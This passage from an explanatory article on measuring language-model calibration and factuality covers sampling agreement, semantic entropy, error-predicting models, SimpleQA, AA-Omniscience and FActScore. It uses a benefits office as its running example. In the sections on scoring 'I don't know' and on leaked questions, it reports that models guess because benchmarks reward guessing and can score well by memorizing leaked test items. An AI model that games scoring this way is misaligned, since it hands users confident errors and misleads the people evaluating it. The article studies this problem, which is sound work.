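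Xiong's group asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses per question. Across five tests, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.178, compared with 0.250 when the model reasoned step by step and stated one figure. But on GSM8K, where the problems need reasoning, it got only 23% right when it listed guesses, against 80% when it reasoned first. A prompt that improves the confidence figure can therefore make the answers much worse, so anyone comparing prompts has to look at both calibration and accuracy.

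Small changes in wording can matter. GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ was 0.234 when Tian's group asked for a single guess and its probability in one reply, and 0.340 when they asked for the probability in a follow-up message. Other changes have little effect. Xiong's group told a version of ChatGPT that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT", and the ECE was 0.274 in one case and 0.281 in the other.

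Alternative answers in the question can also change the model's confidence. A multiple-choice test lists wrong options beside the right one, while an open question requires the model to generate any alternatives itself, so a confidence figure from one format may not hold for the other. A user's suggestions can have a similar effect. Xiong's group added hints with random wrong answers, some vague ("I vaguely remember the answer is") and some that claimed authority ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is"), and used the model's resistance to them as a sign of confidence. The vague hints worked better, and the researchers suspect that a forceful hint sometimes makes the model abandon a correct answer. Residents will give such hints unintentionally, for example by writing that a neighbor told them lodgers don't count.

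### Asking the same question again

Sampling agreement needs no logprobs and no opinion from the model about itself. The evaluator sends the question M more times and counts how many of the new answers match the original:

Agreement = (number of matching answers) / M

The cost rises in proportion to M, the number of samples. Ten samples of a reply with 1,186 output tokens, like the one in OpenAI's example bill, use 11,860 output tokens. The samples also have to be random, because full agreement at a temperature near 0 would mean little.

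Ten samples can measure agreement only in steps of ten percentage points, so the office's 95% threshold would require all ten to match. Ten matches are weaker evidence than they may seem, because if the model gives an answer with a probability of 0.80, all ten samples will still match it about 11% of the time. At 0.90, they will do so 35% of the time.

Even so, agreement tends to be better than stated confidence at separating right from wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason step by step, then compared its stated confidence in a single reply with the agreement among five replies. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.548 for stated confidence and 0.927 for agreement. The gain was smaller on professional law questions, from 0.522 to 0.656. Averaged over five tests, the AUROC was 0.564 for stated confidence and 0.730 for agreement. Asking for several guesses in a single reply gave an average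 AUROC of 0.652. Its ECE was slightly lower than that of agreement, 0.178 against 0.187, and it cost roughly a fifth as much. Sampling more replies improved the results, but the gains became marginal as the number approached thirteen.

The difference between arithmetic and law makes sense because there are many ways to get a sum wrong, so wrong answers to an arithmetic problem vary while right answers agree. In law, a misunderstanding can produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

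Matching answers are easy to count when they are numbers or letters, but with free text the evaluator has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "Lodger's rent counts as income" and "Yes, rent from a lodger is income" go together. "Lodger's rent counts as income, and you must report it within ten days" goes in a separate group, because it entails the shorter answers but they do not entail it. A language model, or a smaller program built for the purpose, checks for entailment.

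Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

Semantic entropy = −Σ₍c₎ p₍c₎ × ln p₍c₎

In this formula, p₍c₎ is the probability of group c. If token probabilities are available, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group to get p₍c₎. Otherwise, the discrete version of the method uses the share of samples in the group, so it works with any API model.

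Suppose the office asks the model for the monthly income limit ten times. Six answers say $1,900, three say $2,100 and one says $2,400. Agreement with the most common answer is 0.6. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the four answers other than $1,900 had all been different, agreement would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23. Unlike agreement, entropy depends on how scattered the minority answers are.

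Grouping answers by meaning prevents false alarms caused by differences in wording. If all ten answers gave the same limit, each in different words, entropy over the exact wordings would be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest value possible with ten samples. Entropy over meanings would be 0. Unlike agreement, entropy is not a probability. The office could use it to rank replies, but could not apply its 95% rule without first measuring how often answers at each level of entropy are right.

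Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic), with ten samples per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.691, and the probability a model gave to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct scored 0.698. The discrete version, which needs only the text, did about as well as the full one, so customers of an API without logprobs lose little.

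The grouping can fail when correct answers differ in detail. Farquhar's group give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The program put them in separate groups because the year alone does not entail the day, and it wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. The same error can occur with benefits questions, since one correct reply may list three required documents and another may add an optional fourth.

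Longer replies take more steps to score. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, samples further replies to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. A sentence that the other replies contradict or don't support is more likely to be invented. Farquhar and colleagues scored individual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online, and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. This method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but it needed many more requests per paragraph.

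No sampling method can detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose the city raised the income limit last spring from $1,900 to $2,100, and the model learned the old figure. The office asks ten times and gets $1,900 ten times. Agreement is 1.0 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, both the best possible values, so the wrong figure goes straight to the resident. Taking a hundred samples would only make the office more confident in it.

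Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that another random draw would have produced a different answer. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighboring one. They say explicitly that the method does not cover errors that a model learned from its training data or repeats because its reasoning fails systematically. Those errors count as misses in the AUROC of 0.790. Because that was still the best score, the researchers infer that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the total in the open models from 2023 that they tested. The share may be smaller in stronger models, which could make fewer arbitrary errors.

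Agreement can also be miscalibrated when the model's errors do vary. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, models that have had only the first round of training are well calibrated over meanings, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. If 60% of such a model's answers share a meaning, that meaning is right about 60% of the time. The paper attributes this to the model in effect having a distribution over meanings before it writes the first word. Preference training can disrupt this calibration, and so can step-by-step reasoning, where the answer takes shape only along the way. Most API models now on sale have had preference training and reason step by step, so the office should not read 60% agreement as a 60% chance of being right until it has checked the model's calibration.

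### Training a second model to predict errors

Ulmer and colleagues get the confidence figure from a separate, much smaller model. Their method, APRICOT (auxiliary prediction of confidence targets), collects the API model's answers to a large set of questions and marks each one right or wrong. It then groups questions on similar topics, calculates the API model's accuracy in each group, and trains the small model to predict that accuracy from the text of a question and its answer. If the API model gets 90% of the questions about rivers right and 40% of those about minor league baseball, the small model learns to give a new baseball answer a low confidence figure.

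The method needs nothing from the API except text. Ulmer and colleagues used 12,000 training questions for each test. Marking that many answers is a lot of work, but each new figure after that takes almost none. They compared the method with token probabilities and stated confidence from GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, the small model had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.69 for length-normalised token probabilities and 0.63 for a stated percentage. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.01 against 0.06. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage in the prompt, the AUROC was 0.81 for the small model, 0.70 for token probabilities and 0.54 for stated confidence. If the office plans to put its rules into the prompt, CoQA is closer to its situation.

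Some numbers in this comparison are hard to accept. When Vicuna, an open model, was asked to express its confidence in words on CoQA, it produced a usable phrase for only 66% of the questions, with a reported ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.45. These scores are inconsistent because a perfectly calibrated model cannot have a Brier score above 0.25. The AUROC figures are probably safer to rely on because they do not depend on the size of the confidence values.

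The small model did respectably even when it saw only the question and not the answer, so it partly learns which topics are difficult for the API model. That is useful for sorting, but it ties the results to the topics and model version in the training data. Ulmer and colleagues warn that questions of a new kind could mislead the small model. If the provider updates the API model, the small model will keep predicting the old version's errors.

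### Which signal to prefer

Later comparisons mostly favour using agreement between repeated answers to sort replies. In the 2026 tests by Ghosh and his co-authors, agreement sorted answers better than stated confidence did, although its ECE was higher. Dai and Wang also found that current models state only a few round numbers, which limits how finely a threshold on stated confidence can separate replies. Stated confidence may still suit a supplier who wants to report a low ECE, but agreement is more useful to the office, which has to decide which replies to hold back.

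Combining the two can help. Xiong's group asked GPT-4 five times for several guesses and estimated the probability of each answer from the order of the guesses. Across six tests, the average ECE was 0.069, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement, while the average AUROC rose only from 0.669 to 0.676. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence instead raised the AUROC on five of the six tests but lowered it from 0.844 to 0.410 on GSM8K.

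The office could also combine the two signals, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers. It would ask for a stated confidence with every reply, pass the low-confidence replies to a caseworker, and sample ten more answers only for the rest. If 60% of replies passed the first stage, the average question would take seven requests instead of eleven. Before choosing an approach, the office would need a few hundred replies marked by caseworkers, to compare the accuracy of the 60% of replies that each signal ranks highest. It would also need to check replies against the current rules, because asking the model again won't reveal mistakes it repeats every time, such as using last year's income limit.

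All these signals are harder to use with agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps, because high confidence at every step can still leave a poor chance of overall success. An agent at the benefits office might look up a resident's file, add up the household's income, apply the limit and write the decision letter. If a task has twenty steps, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 54%.

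In a similar small-scale test, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 break a problem into steps and state a confidence for each, then multiplied the figures. Compared with a single figure given after step-by-step reasoning, this improved the ECE on three of five tests and worsened it on the other two. On GSM8K, the ECE more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.22. Multiplying the figures assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them makes the final answer wrong. In a real task, one misreading can cause several later errors, and a later step can sometimes correct an earlier one.

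Sampling whole runs would avoid those assumptions, but ten runs of a long task are expensive, and an agent that sends letters or changes records cannot safely repeat those actions. The agent could instead sample its next action several times before carrying it out, and stop for a caseworker if the proposals differ. This works for that step, but every proposal builds on the same earlier steps. If the agent opened the wrong resident's file at the start, all the proposals could agree and the letter would still be for the wrong person.

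## Short factual questions and the scoring of "I don't know"

Calculating a calibration score requires judging every answer right or wrong, and short answers are the easiest to judge. In a short-answer test, an evaluator asks a model for one fact at a time, such as the winner of an award or the year of a treaty. The model cannot search the web or consult documents, so it has to recall the fact from its training. A grader, usually another language model, compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Abstentions such as "I don't know" count as not attempted. A supplier can turn these three counts into a factuality score in several ways, which differ mainly in how they treat abstentions, and the choice can determine which model scores highest.

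### How TruthfulQA and SimpleQA choose and grade questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built TruthfulQA from questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They tried their first batch of questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly, then wrote a second batch without that filter. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. A model could therefore be 100% truthful by never answering anything, so they also scored how informative each answer was. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among older tests that have become too easy to reveal much about the best modern models.

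OpenAI built SimpleQA to be harder. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. The trainer also read replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and it stayed in only if the two agreed.

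A reply that contains the right answer can still count as incorrect if it hedges. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply counts as incorrect if it names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too. A reply that tells the user to look it up online counts as not attempted.

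Wei and colleagues also used the questions to check calibration. When they asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, accuracy rose with stated confidence, but the models were consistently overconfident. The researchers then asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the two were roughly equal. However, the researchers counted two answers as the same only if the text matched exactly, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would have counted as different answers. This lowers the measured frequency and may make the model look slightly less overconfident than it was.

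Calibration scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked GPT-4o for its confidence on SimpleQA and on the easier TriviaQA. GPT-4o got 35% right on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.45, and 90% right on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.07. Chhikara also turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test by listing the right answer with three wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.037, which a supplier could round to the 4% on the benefits office's slide. Residents don't supply a list of options with their questions, so the 0.45 would be more relevant to the office.

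### How the scoring rule decides the ranking

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 questions. X gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and abstains on 5. Y gets 40 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 48.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy on questions attempted | 53% | 77% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 45% | 12% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 47% | 23% |
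| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 20% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One point per right answer, one off per error | +5 | +28 |
| One point per right answer, three off per error | −85 | +4 |

X leads on accuracy over all questions, and Y leads on every other measure. A supplier could call any of the three shares of wrong answers a hallucination rate, so X's rate could be 45%, 47% or 90%, depending on the denominator. A hallucination rate is therefore nearly useless for comparing models unless its denominator is given.

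The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy on the questions attempted. For c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n abstentions, it comes to

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An error adds 2 to the denominator and an abstention adds 1, so abstaining lowers the F-score, but by less than a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues point out a loophole: a model always raises its expected F-score by guessing when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold is usually much lower. Compared with abstaining, a guess with probability q of being right adds 2q to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so guessing raises the expected F-score whenever q is greater than F/2, where F is the model's F-score. Y, with an F-score of 0.53, would gain from any guess with a better than 26% chance of being right.

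To close the loophole, Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for an error. Y scores higher than X when p exceeds 10/33, or about 0.30, so X is the better model only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. At p = 9, a model's score is positive only if it gets more than 90% of its attempted questions right, and none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested did.

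Their results from 2024 show the same reversals in real models. The last two columns below follow from the first three.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Incorrect, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | 84% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | 98% | −22.6 |
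| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | 51% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | 21% | −14.5 |

GPT-4o gave more than seven times as many right answers as Claude 3 Haiku, but Haiku scored higher when a point was deducted for each error. Haiku also had by far the lowest share of errors among the questions it didn't get right, although when it did answer, it was wrong nearly four times as often as it was right. Neither score would be a good reason to choose Haiku.

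The penalty columns are also a little unfair to GPT-4o, because its instructions didn't mention a penalty for errors. Instructions can change how often a model abstains. GPT-4o declined 1.0% of the questions in Wei and colleagues' test and 7.9% in Chhikara's, which also asked for a confidence figure. The difference in prompts is a likely cause, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model.

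### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent drew the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The grader has a fourth option, partially correct, for replies such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

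The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. For c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the test defines its hallucination rate as

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The rate's denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. X would score 90% and Y 20%. Jackson and colleagues intend the rate to show how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84% of questions, or about 22% of all questions, which is more than it answered correctly.

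Y's hallucination rate would also rise if it replaced one of its abstentions with a right answer, from 12/60 (20.0%) to 12/59 (20.3%), even though it made no new error. A model can also get a very low rate by hardly ever answering. In older results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, which means it must have declined or partly answered nearly every question that it didn't get right.

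In the 2025 results, only three of the 36 models had more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting and Grok 4 had the best accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong.

Scores are much higher now, even though the test has become harder. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, and it warns against comparing the scores with those from the first version. The company's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates the launch to October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score (the new name for the index) of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy,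 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

With 68% right and a net score of 46, Claude Fable 5.1 must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon isn't in the top three by net score, so it must have got fewer than half right. Fable and Carbon differ in much the same way as X and Y.

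For the benefits office, the most relevant figure is the share of errors among the replies that a resident would receive. Leaving partial answers aside, that is about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 24% for Claude Fable 5.1. Both exceed the 5% that the managers can tolerate. However, residents' questions may be easier than a test written for experts, and the office would put its rules in the prompt instead of relying on the model's memory.

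Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, has a weight of 5%. Of the 15 possible points, X would earn 5.5 and Y 8.0. Someone who looks only at the overall index cannot tell whether a model earned its points by knowing more or by abstaining more.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

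In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess partly because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Even a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Developers train and select models to do well on such tests, and the resulting models guess when they don't know the answer.

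Kalai and colleagues do not think that more hallucination tests would solve the problem, because a developer would still lose points on every ordinary test by teaching a model to abstain. They want the tests that already dominate leaderboards to change their scoring. Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and tell the model that an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

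q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. An error loses 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. The office's limit of one error in twenty corresponds to a threshold of 95%, where an error loses 19 points. At that threshold, X would score −805 and Y −188, so the office would do better to have caseworkers answer all 100 questions than to use either model.

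Such a test could repeat the same questions at several thresholds. A well-calibrated model would answer fewer of them as the threshold rose, and would be right often enough at each threshold to justify answering. An evaluator could check this through any API, because the check requires only the model's text and no confidence figure.

AA-Omniscience already follows part of this proposal, but its prompt doesn't quite match its scoring. An error loses one point, so it is worth answering whenever the probability of being correct is above 50%. The prompt, however, tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A model that treated "confident" as 90% sure would abstain on many questions where answering would have raised its score. Stating the 50% threshold in the prompt would remove the ambiguity.

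One objection to penalizing errors is that the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary, as Wei and colleagues admit. Since the penalty can reverse a ranking, a developer could argue for whichever value suits its model. The office at least has a reason to choose 19, but a general leaderboard has no such reason because its readers include both people writing quiz questions and people checking drug doses.

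Penalties for wrong answers can also reward a model for being useless. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth of the 36 models in their 2025 results. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. But when a model abstains, a caseworker in the office has to answer the question instead. Scoring an abstention as 0 makes sense only if the points for right and wrong answers already account for that extra work.

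A model can follow a confidence threshold only as well as it can estimate its chance of being right. The models that Wei and colleagues tested overstated their confidence. A model that puts its confidence at 95% but is right only 70% of the time will answer questions it should skip and lose points. A new scoring rule would expose this overconfidence, but better scores would require training the model to estimate its chance of being right more accurately.

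Leaderboards may also explain only part of the guessing. In 2024, Anthropic's models abstained on between 35% and 75% of SimpleQA's questions while GPT-4o abstained on 1%, although their developers faced much the same accuracy-based tests. Developers evidently have some control over how often their models abstain. The incentive Kalai and colleagues describe could still lead every developer's models to guess more than they otherwise would, but the difference in abstention suggests that changing the tests would be only part of a solution. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose a less disruptive step, keeping existing scores and adding a calibration column to the leaderboards, which they regard as compatible with changing the tests.

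### Why a calibrated model can still state falsehoods

Some errors would occur even if no test rewarded guessing. Kalai and Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that has only been pretrained must produce some false statements if it is calibrated. They use "calibrated" in a different sense from the one behind ECE. In their sense, a model is calibrated if each group of statements that it produces with about the same probability appears as often in real text as in the model's output. This does not depend on how sure the model says it is.

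Birthdays illustrate the argument. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 sentences that give someone's birthday, and 2,000 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. A standard result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, implies that about 20% of the birthday sentences in fresh text will give birthdays that the training text never mentioned. To match real text, the model must also give birthdays it has never seen in about 20% of its birthday sentences. It cannot work out a person's birthday from other facts, so nearly all of those sentences will be false.

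The argument gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training text or answers that follow a rule, such as sums. The office's problem cases are more like birthdays, because a new income limit may appear only on one page of the city's website and can't be worked out by reasoning.

None of this means a model behind an API must produce false statements. Post-training can teach it to answer "I don't know" when someone asks for an obscure birthday. The model then imitates real text less closely, so it loses some calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but it makes fewer false statements. The 4% ECE on the supplier's slide doesn't rule out false statements, since ECE can be low even when most answers are wrong.

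A separate line of theory holds that any language model must fail on some inputs, however well it is trained. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that these failures can still be rare, given enough good training data. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's result, because the share of false statements they predict also shrinks as fewer facts appear only once in the training data.

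### Wrong reference answers and hard questions

Short-answer tests contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers as wrong. The grader was wrong in 15 of these cases and the trainer in 13. The other 28 came from problems with the questions, such as reputable sources that disagree or a question with two correct answers. This suggests that SimpleQA has an error rate of about 3%.

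An error rate of 3% in a benchmark's answer key barely matters while models get 40% right, but it matters more as scores rise and penalties grow. A model that knew every answer would get about 97% on accuracy. If it also lost nine points for each answer marked wrong, it would score only 97 − 27 = 70 out of 100.

Choosing questions because models failed them increases the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 80% of the sound ones correctly. It fails 194 of the 970 sound questions and appears to fail all 30 faulty ones. Keeping only the failed questions leaves 224, of which 30 are faulty, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 13%.

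Haas and colleagues at Google revised SimpleQA, starting from its 4,326 questions. They kept only one question per source document and deleted near-duplicates (the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded). They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and evened out the mix of topics and answer types, which left 1,218 questions. They then removed 145 of these, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That share may be high partly because they had favored hard questions at several earlier steps.

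They also changed how the grader scores numerical answers. For the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, it now accepts any answer within about 5% of the reference figure, but small counts still have to match exactly. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. They then dropped the easiest questions to cut the set to 1,000, which lowered the score to 55.6.

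That was still the highest score in their September 2025 results, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.3. Claude Opus 4 scored only 28.3, mainly because it attempted just 35.5% of the questions. It answered 54.1% of those correctly, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%. With web search, models answered nearly every question correctly, so the scores are of little use for judging a service that looks things up.

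Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to decide which questions were hard. A model that helped select the questions is at a disadvantage, because they kept the questions it got wrong. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the original SimpleQA, and two newer Claude models lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point, so the disadvantage doesn't seem to have carried over to every related model. Wei and colleagues worried about the same effect in the original, and took the low scores of Anthropic's models as a sign that the questions were hard for more than just OpenAI's models.

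Short factual tests commonly keep only the questions that models find difficult. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that starts with questions many users were interested in, all with answers in Wikipedia, and then drops those that weren't difficult for models. Because such a test leaves out easy questions, a score of 55% doesn't mean that 55% of a model's everyday answers are true. The score can help compare models, provided that none of them was used to choose the questions.

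### Leaked questions

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training text of later models, which can then score well by memorizing the test. Such leaks are especially hard to detect in tests of recall, because these tests are meant to measure what a model remembers from training. About 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions have Wikipedia as a source. A model that learned an answer from Wikipedia deserves the point, but one that learned it from a published copy of the test probably doesn't know the neighboring facts in the same article.

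Keeping most of the questions private offers some protection. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the 6,000 questions in the first version so that developers could use them (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). It removed all 600 from version 1.1 and published a new sample. When it launched the new version, it compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, with the public questions very slightly harder. This mainly shows that the two sets were about equally difficult at the start, since developers had hardly had time to train on the new sample. The comparison will be more useful later, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

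Each time someone tests a model through an API, the questions pass through the provider's servers, even if they are private, but the reference answers don't. A buyer can check for leaks by writing new questions from the same sources as the published ones and comparing accuracy on the two sets. With 400 questions in each set and accuracy near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about seven percentage points, so only a larger gap would be good evidence of a leak.

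## Long answers checked claim by claim

A resident who asks how to get help with rent needs several facts in one reply, including the income limit, the papers to bring and the deadline. If nine statements in the reply are true and the tenth gives the wrong deadline, marking the whole reply right or wrong would be misleading. Evaluators therefore usually split a long answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check them one at a time. A figure like "92% factual" can mean that 92% of these claims passed.

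### From a reply to a percentage

Suppose the model tells a resident: "You qualify if your household earns less than $2,100 a month. Bring your lease and two payslips. It has to reach us by the 15th." A grader, either a person or a language model, splits this into four claims, about the income limit, the lease, the payslips and the deadline. The grader then rewrites any claim that is unclear on its own, so the last one becomes "An application for rent help must reach the city's benefits office by the 15th of the month". Finally, the grader checks each claim against a reference source, here the city's published rules, and labels it supported or unsupported. If the rules support three of the four claims, the reply scores 75%.

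The score for a set of replies can be either the average of the replies' individual scores or the share of all their claims that are supported. Suppose one reply has two claims, both supported, and another has twenty, ten of them supported. The average is 75%, but only 12 of the 22 claims, or 55%, are supported. A supplier whose model does best in short replies would look better with the average.

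### FActScore and its biographies

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used the first method. The researchers asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. The systems were OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web before answering. Freelancers split each biography into claims, starting from a list drafted by InstructGPT, and a second group checked the claims against English Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography. When two people labelled the same material, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

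FActScore = average over attempted answers of (supported claims / all claims)

| System | Biographies attempted | Claims per biography | FActScore | Supported share of the claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 65% |
| Perplexity AI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 85% |

The last column is calculated from the published label counts. The freelancers could mark a claim irrelevant instead of checking it, and the published scores match the counts only if irrelevant claims are counted in the denominator, so irrelevant claims lower a score just as false ones do. This lowers Perplexity AI's score of 71.5% the most, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

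ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. Perplexity AI also did much worse on rare people, although it could look them up. Its citations did not indicate which sentences to trust, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had them.

Human checking is too expensive for comparing many models, so Min and colleagues also built automated graders. These retrieve passages from Wikipedia, put them in a prompt with the claim, and ask a language model whether the claim is true or false. With ChatGPT as the grader, the three systems scored 47.6%, 65.1% and 72.3%, each higher than its score from human checkers. When ChatGPT graded without the passages, its own biographies scored 90.1%.

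The paper's abstract reports an error rate below 2%, using the most accurate grader for each system. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, that grader combined a small open model with a second method, but the same combination scored Perplexity AI ten points too low. Someone grading a new system has no human labels for choosing a grader, so the expected error is larger.

A grader can also get the total nearly right while misjudging many individual claims. One that tossed a coin for every claim would report about 50% for every system, which is only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. As a grader, ChatGPT was better than the small open model at judging single claims, but most of its mistakes were in accepting unsupported claims. The open model combination made mistakes in both directions, which largely cancelled out in the total.

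### Searching the web for evidence

The city's rules on rent help are unlikely to be in Wikipedia. LongFact, a 2024 test that asks for long answers, came with a grader called SAFE (search-augmented factuality evaluator), which looks for evidence on the web instead. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model extracts self-contained claims from the answer. For each claim, it writes a Google search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

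SAFE reads only snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows under each link. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE can reject a true claim because the evidence is further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. For example, the office's current income limit might be in a table inside a PDF, while the snippet shows last year's amount.

Fan and colleagues measured how often such graders make mistakes by having two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The students judged whether the cited source supported each claim, and they agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims. SAFE agreed with the students' consensus on 81.8%, and a new grader that reads full documents agreed with it on 87.9%. That difference is about seven claims, so it is weak evidence that the new grader is better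 in general. Research papers are also a hard case for SAFE, which works well for facts found in encyclopedias.

### How much the reader wants to know

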